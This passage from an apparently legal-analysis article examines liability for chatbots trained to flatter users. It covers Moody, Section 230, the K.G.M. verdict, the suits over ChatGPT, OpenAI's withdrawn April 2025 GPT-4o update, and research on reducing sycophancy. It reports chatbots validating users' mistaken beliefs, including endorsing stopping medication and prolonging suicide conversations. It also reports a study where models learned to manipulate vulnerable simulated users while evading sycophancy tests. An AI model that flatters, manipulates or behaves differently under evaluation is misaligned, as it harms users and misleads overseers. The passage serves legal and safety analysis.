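Kuhl answered the defence with an analogy from *Winter*, the mushroom case. A book of Shakespeare's sonnets consists of paper and ideas, and only the paper may be a product. She compared the platforms' design features to the paper. She also accepted that the companies would have a good defence to any claim that they had steered children towards particular harmful videos. A federal court had dismissed such a suit against Netflix, which had allegedly used its recommendations to push a series about suicide on vulnerable children.

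Comparing a product's design to paper and its content to a sonnet printed on it works for endless scrolling, which operates the same way whatever the videos show. The comparison works less well for a language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters that determine the model's words, so the design can't be separated from the content.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the US Supreme Court's main statement on feeds. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards. The majority did not decide whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that an algorithm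 that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like deserves the same protection. She also asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company lets a large language model decide what content is "hateful".

The Ninth Circuit followed this reasoning in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a challenge to a California law that restricts personalized feeds for children unless a parent consents. It refused to block the feed rules for all feeds at once, because whether a feed is expressive depends on facts about the particular algorithm. But it blocked a provision on hiding the number of "likes" on a post, which it regarded as regulating content.

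If a court held a developer liable for rewarding a chatbot for agreeing with users, the developer would argue that the state was penalizing a viewpoint by making it build a chatbot that contradicts people more. The plaintiff would argue that the developer set the reward before anyone used the chatbot, and that the reward was higher for telling users what they wanted to hear, on any subject.

A signal built from thumbs-up clicks fits the plaintiff's account. It responds to what users do, like the feeds that the *Moody* majority did not rule on, and conveys no opinion about blood-pressure tablets. The account is less convincing if the developer has written down why its chatbot should be supportive and has trained it towards that tone. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, resembles the content standards in *Moody*. This creates an odd incentive, because a developer that thought hard about how its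 chatbot should talk would have a better constitutional defence than one that chased clicks without thinking.

The kind of harm matters too. In her later rulings, Kuhl distinguished *Moody* because the allegedly addictive features affected users whatever content they viewed. A chatbot might learn to end every answer with another question because longer sessions earned a higher reward. A teenager who lost sleep as a result would have a claim much like the one about scrolling. The man with the tablets would not, because his stroke followed from what the chatbot told him. If the same reward had produced excessive praise for his poetry, he would have had nothing to sue about. His lawyers could rely on *Weirum*, but they could not argue that the content was irrelevant.

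Whether a court accepts the claim may also depend on what the plaintiff asks it to order. A developer ordered to give thumbs-up clicks less weight could still train its chatbot to express any view of medicine. But if the court ordered it to penalize answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief, someone would have to decide which beliefs are mistaken. That may be acceptable for drug interactions, but on politics or religion a court would probably see it as control of ideas.

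A developer can still lose even if its reward signal is expressive. As Kuhl noted, governments can impose reasonable limits on the time, place and manner of speech if the limits are unrelated to its content, serve a significant interest, are narrowly tailored and leave people other ways to communicate. A limit on the weight of an approval signal has a fair chance of meeting that standard, but liability for rewarding agreement with particular opinions would face a much stricter test.

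### Section 230 and other people's content

Section 230 bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from someone else. Congress wanted to let services remove offensive posts without becoming liable for every post they missed.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit considered Snapchat's "Speed Filter", which let users display their driving speed on a photo or video. The parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash, minutes after one of them had used the filter, alleged that many users expected a reward for reaching 100 miles per hour. The court held that Section 230 did not apply, because the claim concerned Snap's duty as a designer and Snap could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the same court had protected a website whose algorithms recommended discussion groups about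 drugs to a man who later died from heroin laced with fentanyl. The harm in that case came from other users' posts and messages.

Infinite scrolling falls between the two cases, and judges have disagreed about it. Gonzalez Rogers held in 2023 that Section 230 barred design claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use, but not about parental controls, age checks or filters that alter a person's appearance. Kuhl took the opposite view of scrolling. Meta raised the point again in *Christina Arlington Smith v. TikTok Inc* (2025), arguing that the feature had merely led a plaintiff known as K.G.M. to watch other people's content. Kuhl answered that a feature can create liability even if it works by impelling someone to keep consuming harmful content. K.G.M. had testified that scrolling itself harmed her, and Meta had not objected to that testimony. Kuhl left a jury to decide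 whether the feature or the content had caused the injury.

Meta tried to have the Ninth Circuit settle the federal dispute early, but in August 2026 a panel dismissed its appeals in an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026), *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The panel reasoned that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so a company cannot appeal until the trial court has finished with the case. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) points out that the court avoided deciding the merits. The ruling helps plaintiffs considerably, because a defendant that loses an early Section 230 motion in a federal court in the Ninth Circuit can no longer delay discovery with an immediate appeal.

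Another state judge has sided with Kuhl in a tentative ruling. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that Beth McGowen, in Santa Clara County, tentatively ruled that Section 230 does not protect TikTok from California's claims about algorithms that keep children scrolling.

Of the three defences, this one should be the easiest for a plaintiff to overcome in a case about a reward signal. The chatbot, rather than another user, wrote the answer about the tablets. The developer chose the signal and could change it without removing anything a third party wrote. Even if the model only rearranges text it learned from the internet, as a developer might argue, the developer contributes the training that rewards some arrangements over others. The defence would be stronger where a chatbot searches the web and passes on what it finds. If a model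 learned to favour popular forum posts and quoted one that told patients to stop their medicine, the case would start to resemble *Dyroff*.

### The K.G.M. verdict

Kuhl's court held the first trial in the Los Angeles cases. Jury selection began on 27 January 2026, in a proceeding with thousands of cases, according to *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity* (Batt, 2026). The product claims were no longer in the case, so K.G.M.'s claims against Meta and YouTube were for negligence and negligent failure to warn.

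Before trial, K.G.M. testified that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction to social media, and that social media use contributed to her anxiety and depression. An expert witness concluded that such features could cause these harms. On warnings, K.G.M.'s mother testified that she learned of the dangers from a television programme long after her daughter had started using the apps, and that she would never have given her a phone if she had known. The plaintiffs argued that the companies built these features to maximize the time young people spent on the platforms, and with it advertising revenue. At trial, K.G.M.'s lawyers questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the company's internal goals for time spent.

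In March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta's share of the compensatory damages was therefore $2.1 million.

The verdict rested on negligence and failure to warn, so it is not a finding that Instagram or YouTube was a defective product. It didn't concern a language model either, but it is relevant because a recommendation system also has an objective, and the plaintiffs used the companies' pursuit of engagement to explain the features' design. K.G.M. did not have to prove how much weight a ranking formula gave to watch time. Someone injured by a chatbot might likewise win a negligence case with evidence of the developer's goals and the behaviour that followed, without proving the reward weight. The verdict doesn't bind other courts,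 though, and the "whatever the content" reasoning fits K.G.M.'s complaint of compulsive use better than it would fit a complaint about bad medical advice.

### What plaintiffs allege about ChatGPT

The suits against OpenAI plead strict product liability and negligence together. In the petition filed with the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs said the first eight cases shared the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. The features they listed were a memory that stores personal details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going and constant availability. Apart from memory and availability, these are model behaviors that training could have produced.

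One of those cases is *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. In the amended complaint, the Raines allege that GPT-4o was "engineered to deliver sycophantic responses that uncritically flattered and validated users". They infer this mainly from the transcripts, in which the chatbot repeatedly prolonged conversations about suicide. They plead a design defect under both of California's tests. The defects they list are conflicting directives, the lack of a mechanism to end conversations about self-harm, and features that maximize engagement. None of these is a reward signal, although the engagement features could easily be the result of one.

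The Raines' most specific allegations concern the Model Spec. They say that from 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. They allege that a new version in May 2024 included instructions to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation", and that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. The complaint describes these changes as reprogramming. That is an overstatement, because the Spec is not the training objective. The changes may still be good evidence of what the company wanted, but the Raines would need internal records to show that a reward signal changed as well.

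The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission was about the April 2025 update, which OpenAI released two weeks after Adam died. It shows that OpenAI's training could produce sycophancy, but not how OpenAI trained the version Adam used.

Some of the Raines' allegations would support a negligence claim even if a court decided that ChatGPT was not a product. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week and tested GPT-4o mostly on single prompts. They say the model scored 100% on a single-prompt self-harm test, but 73.5% when OpenAI later used longer conversations.

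*Lyons v. OpenAI* is a federal case brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports the allegation that the chatbot's sycophancy, together with its memory of earlier conversations, deepened Soelberg's paranoid delusions. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because it overlapped with a state suit over the mother's death.

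The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement. Many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled with states in August.

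| Case | Allegation closest to training | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases (JCCP 5431), including *Raine* | OpenAI designed GPT-4o to flatter users and prolong conversations | On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of twelve cases and paused them until a trial judge took over |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Sycophancy and memory deepened a user's delusions | On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case in favour of the state proceedings |
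| Eight state suits | Sycophancy served to increase engagement and dependency | The states filed on 14 October 2026 |

Neither judge ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its answers are speech or whether Section 230 applies. Murphy's order barred further challenges to the complaints during the pause. It also barred motions to compel discovery, which plaintiffs would need if OpenAI refused to hand over its reward signals. Seeborg found only that the state proceedings might not resolve everything in the federal case. He reasoned that a company may know different things about the risk of suicide and the risk of violence towards others, so the two failure-to-warn claims could have different outcomes.

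The attorneys general may be able to avoid the argument about products, since their main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public. The training objective could still matter as evidence. For example, records showing that OpenAI rewarded its model for longer conversations would be hard to reconcile with the Model Spec's commitment not to optimize for unhelpful time on the site.

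## Showing that a safer training objective was available

If the case of the man with the tablets survives those early defences, his lawyers will need to propose a better way of training the model. The *Restatement* requires claimants to propose an alternative. In California, the developer has to justify its design, but a claimant with no alternative to propose would still be at a disadvantage.

A demand that the developer "train for honesty" would be too vague to test. The lawyers would have to identify the reward signal at fault and say what should have replaced it. They would also need evidence that the developer could have made the change when it trained the model, and an estimate of how much less useful the change would have made the model. They might argue, for example, that the approval signal caused the flattery, that lowering the signal's weight from 0.8 to 0.4 would have reduced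 it, that the developer had trained an earlier model at 0.4, and that users had found that model almost as helpful.

### Changes a claimant could propose

A claimant could propose removing the signal, lowering its weight, adding a counterweight, or blocking the release of a model that fails a test. The table applies each change to the invented example, again assuming that β is 0.1 and that the starting model flatters 20% of the time.

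| Change | Setting | Flattering answers | Evidence the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approval weight 0.8 | 40% | |
| Remove the signal | Approval weight 0 | 1% | A training run without the signal |
| Lower its weight | Approval weight 0.4 | 8% | Training runs at several weights |
| Add a counterweight | Approval weight 0.8, minus 0.1 for endorsing a mistaken belief | 20% | A reliable way to detect agreement, and a training run with the penalty |
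| Block release | Approval weight 0.8, but the previous model stays in service | Same as the previous model | A test available at the time that the new model would have failed |

Retraining without the signal, which engineers call an ablation, would also show the signal's benefits. A model trained without thumbs-down clicks might flatter less but make more of the mistakes that users used to report. To argue for a lower weight, an expert would need results from models trained at several weights, because small changes in weight can have negligible or large effects.

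Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest counterweight that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It takes points off answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief:

**penalty = β × log(A ÷ C)**

A is the average of *e*^(reward ÷ β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and C is the same average over its correcting answers. If C is larger than A, the penalty is zero. With one answer of each kind, as in the tablets example, the penalty is the gap between their rewards, 1.32 − 1.22 = 0.1. The two answers then earn the same reward, so flattery stays at the starting model's 20%. The researchers proved that, of all the models that meet this limit, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model the developer would otherwise have trained. A claimant could therefore argue that the penalty changes the rest of the developer's design as little as possible.

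In practice the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply beliefs without stating them, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues also left open how much less useful the correction would make the model. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing among candidate answers, so at least a rough version of the idea was public by then.

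Blocking a release doesn't change the objective at all, so it fits a negligence claim better than a product claim.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of a reward change that went wrong in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model.

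The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

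The company's usual checks did not catch the problem. Results from its tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no deployment test tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but testers did not explicitly flag it during internal hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

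OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that measure even if its advice has got worse, so the good result was weaker evidence than it looked.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law collected users' reports from the period, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. In its first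 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### What the update would prove about an alternative

Someone injured during those few days could use the rollback as strong evidence of a feasible alternative, if the judge let the jury hear about it. The safer model had been in use the week before, and OpenAI restored it in about a day.

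The rollback would be much weaker evidence against the thumbs-up signal itself. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and says that each of the combined changes may have played a part. It has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Georgetown Law reports another possible cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A claimant could propose the same update without the thumbs-up signal, but OpenAI has never said it trained such a model. Its records might contain something close, because the company tests changes separately before combining them. Restoring the old model also gave up any improvements from the other changes, and OpenAI has not said how large those were.

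The rollback would help Adam Raine's parents less. Adam died before the update, so they need an alternative safer than the version he used, and OpenAI may have just gone back to that version.

OpenAI later changed its training to reduce sycophancy. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy, using conversations that resembled real ones, and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes another update, in October 2025, that drew on more than 170 mental health experts and was intended to improve replies to people in distress. OpenAI says the update reduced the number of replies that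 fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%.

GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than one reward signal, so these figures don't measure the effect of the signal alone. They also reflect what OpenAI could do in August and October, not in April. A claimant could reply that if OpenAI could build a sycophancy signal within four months of the rollback, it could have built one before the update if it had thought the problem urgent.

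Researchers had described the danger of training on user feedback five months before OpenAI released the update, which was reason to treat that danger as urgent. In November 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported training a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the experiment can't show how often a commercial model would do this.

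The same experiment makes it harder to argue that a release test would have been enough. Sycophancy tests were available, including two public sets listed by Georgetown Law, but Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often did no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour. A claimant would therefore have to run a particular test on the April model, or find a record that OpenAI had run it, before saying the model would have failed it.

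### Answers that nobody can trace to a line of programming

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes a more basic objection to any alternative design, which is that nobody can link a language model's output to a specific piece of programming. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) discuss a similar gap in systems that act independently. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches other AI agents that copy protected material. They propose that courts assess the people who built and used such a system by examining its observable features, including the goals it pursues and its safety architecture.

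A claim about a design can rest on how often the design fails, just as an engineer can show that one tyre bursts more often than another without explaining any single burst. The equivalent test for a language model is to train two versions in the same way except for one element, ask both the same questions and compare how often they go wrong.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested how training for a warmer tone affects accuracy. The researchers took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on the result. The warm models' error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than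 the originals'. The researchers then trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so the warmth caused the extra errors, not the retraining or the choice of conversations.

The experiment used example answers, so it tested a choice of training data rather than a reward weight. An expert could compare two reward weights in the same way. The researchers also isolated the cause without finding any "line" responsible for it, which is encouraging for claimants.

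Comparing successive releases is much less informative. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the study behind the sycophancy rates of 9% and 25%, describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy. The company wrote artificial relationship dilemmas in which the user pushes back, had its model Claude answer each one twice, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the drop was due to the new training data, because it had no version of the model trained without that data. A claimant who relied on the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would have the same problem.

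### What safer training costs

A developer can also argue that any new objective will bring new faults, much as GM's experts objected to the Mustang's frame. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give this argument some support, though the drawbacks vary greatly with the method.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had a model answer a question, then trained it to give the same answer when the user suggested a wrong one. They compared this "consistency training" with other methods, and used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to check whether the model had lost general ability. These are their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

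| Training | Avoided sycophancy | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Consistency training on the model's own answers | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Training to prefer its unprompted answer to its swayed one | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from an older, weaker model | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Consistency training lowered accuracy by about one point, while training on the older model's answers lowered it by 24 points and also made the model more sycophantic. On a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 27B, consistency training raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from 67.8% to 79.5% and slightly improved exam accuracy. The claimant's expert would point to consistency training and the developer's expert to the failures. The dispute would then depend on whether a competent team at the time would have known which method to choose.

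An exam score can miss other kinds of damage. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained to resist pressure would still accept good evidence. They trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user insisted that it was wrong. On a fact-checking test, the rate at which one of Meta's Llama models gave in to pressure fell by 32.9 percentage points. But when the model had started with a wrong answer and the user supplied a note containing the right one, the rate at which it corrected itself fell by 53.7 points. A medical chatbot that behaved this way might resist a patient's wishful thinking but also repeat its own mistake after the patient had copied out the correct information from the drug's leaflet.

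After training on both skills together, the Llama model gave in 26.4 points less often on the same test and accepted evidence slightly more often. This combined training is the better alternative design and kept most of the benefit, but it was not reliable. On maths problems it made the same model give in more often, and in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and test, the two skills did not both improve.

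Other results suggest that the training method matters. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning reduced sycophancy far more than fine-tuning on example answers did, while simply having a model reason step by step often increased sycophancy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods that reliably reduced reward hacking also increased sycophancy. The likely reason is that the models were already consistently sycophantic, so training for consistency reinforced the sycophancy.

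Users may also dislike the safer model. Anthropic gave its models conversations in which older models might have been sycophantic and tested whether the new responses would change course. Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic says it trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. A claimant could cite Haiku as proof that stronger pushback was feasible, while the developer could cite the same passage as proof that users could find it excessive. Opus still did very well on Anthropic's main sycophancy test, which complicates both arguments.

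None of these faults rules out a safer objective, but each belongs on the cost side of the risk-utility comparison.

### Weighing the change

An invented calculation shows how the comparison might work. Suppose a safer objective would reduce harmful replies from 4 to 1 per million, over 500 million conversations. That is 1,500 fewer harmful replies. If 1 harmful reply in 1,000 leads to an injury, and the average injury is valued at $5 million, the expected harm avoided is:

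**500,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × $5,000,000 = $7.5 million**

If the change would have cost $3 million in retraining and lost usefulness, the safer objective was worth adopting. But the result depends heavily on how often a harmful reply injures someone:

| Chance of injury per harmful reply | Injuries avoided | Harm avoided | Better choice at a cost of $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | $7.5 million | Safer objective |
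| 1 in 2,500 | 0.6 | $3 million | Tie |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.3 | $1.5 million | Existing objective |

That chance is very hard to estimate because transcripts rarely show what people did next, a limit Anthropic acknowledges in its study of personal guidance. New faults in the safer model can also make its cost exceed its savings. If the model's resistance to correction caused one additional injury, the cost would rise to $8 million, more than the $7.5 million saved.

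Lost usefulness could easily outweigh everything else. Spread over 500 million conversations, $7.5 million is only 1.5 cents each. If the safer model reduced the value of the average conversation by more than that, the developer would win the argument even if retraining were free. But retraining is a one-time expense, while the harm continues for as long as the model is in use. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, 500 million conversations was about one per weekly user. If the $3 million were all for retraining, ten weeks of use at that rate would justify the change even at 1 injury in 5,000 harmful replies.

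Jurors need not reduce an injury to a sum like this, and many would resist doing so. The calculation is more useful for showing which facts the experts should argue about, such as the rate of harmful replies. In a test of a million conversations with each model, the old model would give about four harmful replies and the new one about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty million conversations with each would produce about 80 and 20, which is convincing, but a claimant could hardly run a test that large without the developer's models and data.

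## Obtaining training records and having them admitted in court

In an American lawsuit, a claimant obtains the developer's models and data through discovery, the stage when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. The closest precedents for a claim about a reward signal are copyright suits over AI training data and a case about the software in a Toyota Camry. In the copyright suits, the parties have argued over access for more than two years.

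### Preserving the evidence

A company that expects a lawsuit has to suspend its routine deletion of relevant material, which lawyers call a "litigation hold". The hold may begin too late for the man with the tablets. Training produces many checkpoints and huge numbers of scored answers, and a developer has little reason to store most of them once it has picked a model to release, so it might have deleted them months before his stroke. Retiring the model is less of a problem if the developer keeps a copy that experts can run. His lawyers should therefore write to the developer early and ask it to keep the reward models and training settings as well as his conversations.

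The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and reminded the company a month later to preserve ChatGPT's output. In January 2025 the Times and other news publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to keep all of it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025, *Order*) at first refused, but on 13 May 2025 she directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" every chat log it would otherwise delete. The order included chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase or that privacy laws might require it to erase.

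OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still has to keep new logs from accounts linked to a list of news websites. It also has to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

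In July 2026 the publishers, whom the court calls the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI made tens of billions of chat logs unsearchable by compressing them on at least 24 occasions, destroyed nearly all the logs from its API (the service through which other companies use its models), and kept deleting chats after the May order. OpenAI denies obstructing discovery. It called the motion an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

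A developer that loses important records may face only a mild penalty. The lawyer Michael Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes the threshold in Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e). A judge can act only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. A developer that carelessly overwrote a checkpoint would therefore probably avoid that instruction. It might also offer to retrain the model from the surviving settings, but training involves chance, so the new model would not be identical to the lost one.

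Deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit is even harder to penalize. In mid-2022, OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2, two training datasets it had made from pirated books. The authors suing OpenAI argued that this was spoliation (the destruction or alteration of evidence). A finding of spoliation would have let them see the related legal advice. Magistrate Judge Wang rejected the argument because legal uncertainty about the books was not enough to show that OpenAI expected a lawsuit. OpenAI later recovered versions of both datasets, though the authors say they are incomplete.

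### Inspecting trade secrets

Developers treat reward weights as trade secrets, and California law gives trade secrets some protection even in litigation. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a failed tyre wanted the formulas for its rubber. A California appeal court held that they first had to show specifically why they needed the formulas to prove their case. Their expert had not explained how the formulas would help him reach a conclusion, so the court denied them access. An expert who wants a reward formula should be ready to explain what it would reveal that tests on the public chatbot could not.

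When a claimant shows a need, judges usually allow inspection under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. *Bookout v. Toyota* is the best-known example involving software. In 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry accelerated out of control in Oklahoma, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Her lawyers blamed the electronic throttle. NASA had already spent ten months looking for an electronic cause of such accidents and found none, as Claims Journal's *Toyota Acceleration Defect Caused Deaths and Injury, Lawyer Says* (2013) reports. A National Academy of Sciences panel agreed that regulators were justified in closing their investigation, but said nobody could rule out a software fault.

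The Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) reproduces an account by Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert. From January 2012, Barr led seven engineers who read Toyota's source code in a secure room in Maryland. According to Barr's slides, the team worked under confidentiality agreements, and the code covered vehicles from about 2002 to 2010. Lawyers had less access than engineers. In the parallel federal cases, Judge James Selna gave access to one person from each of seven law firms, though one of the firms, Beasley Allen, later got access for a second lawyer.

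Barr's report ran to more than 800 pages. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) describes what he and another expert, Philip Koopman, told the jury. Toyota's code had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change, and Koopman considered ten to be about the limit. Toyota's engineers had not reviewed each other's code, and the company had not checked the code on a second processor from a supplier. Barr concluded that the failure of one software task, known at trial as "Task X", had more likely than not caused the crash. In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before it could consider punitive damages.

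*Bookout* shows that outside experts can examine a company's most closely guarded software and may find faults that a government review missed. Barr could read the code and name the task he thought had failed, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way. An expert would need to run the model and the reward model that trained it, so the inspection room would need a lot of computing power.

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI for copyright infringement had trouble with much simpler searches. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that neither side could search OpenAI's training data quickly. Wang approved an inspection "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches while they were running, and that its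 engineers erased programs and results from one machine. The plaintiffs then spent three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run instead. They now allege that OpenAI had already run such searches.

The dispute over chat logs followed a similar course. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, but OpenAI then proposed to hand over only those a search marked as relevant. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Log Jam* quotes her finding that producing them all was "proportional to the needs of the case", given that OpenAI had kept tens of billions of logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

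By then OpenAI had delivered the logs with 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted set that month. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Some developers have resisted less. OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a letter to the court that Anthropic had offered five million prompts and answers in a music publishers' case without filtering them for relevance.

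Twenty million logs would be very useful to someone injured by a chatbot, because a sample that large can show how often even a rare fault occurs. The logs in the publishers' case may not suit that purpose, because redactions could hide medical details and a protective order normally limits evidence to the case in which a party produced it. The publishers' original request also stopped at November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. But the orders are a good precedent for demanding a large random sample instead of the few conversations a developer considers relevant.

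The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents, written answers and testimony while it investigates, before suing, and can ask a court to enforce the demand. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. That request could well cover an internal account of a reward signal that went wrong. The FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, so injured people would not automatically get these documents. They could ask the developer for them in discovery, and a developer that had already gathered them for the FTC would find it harder to argue that doing so was too much work.

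### Safety reviews that involve lawyers

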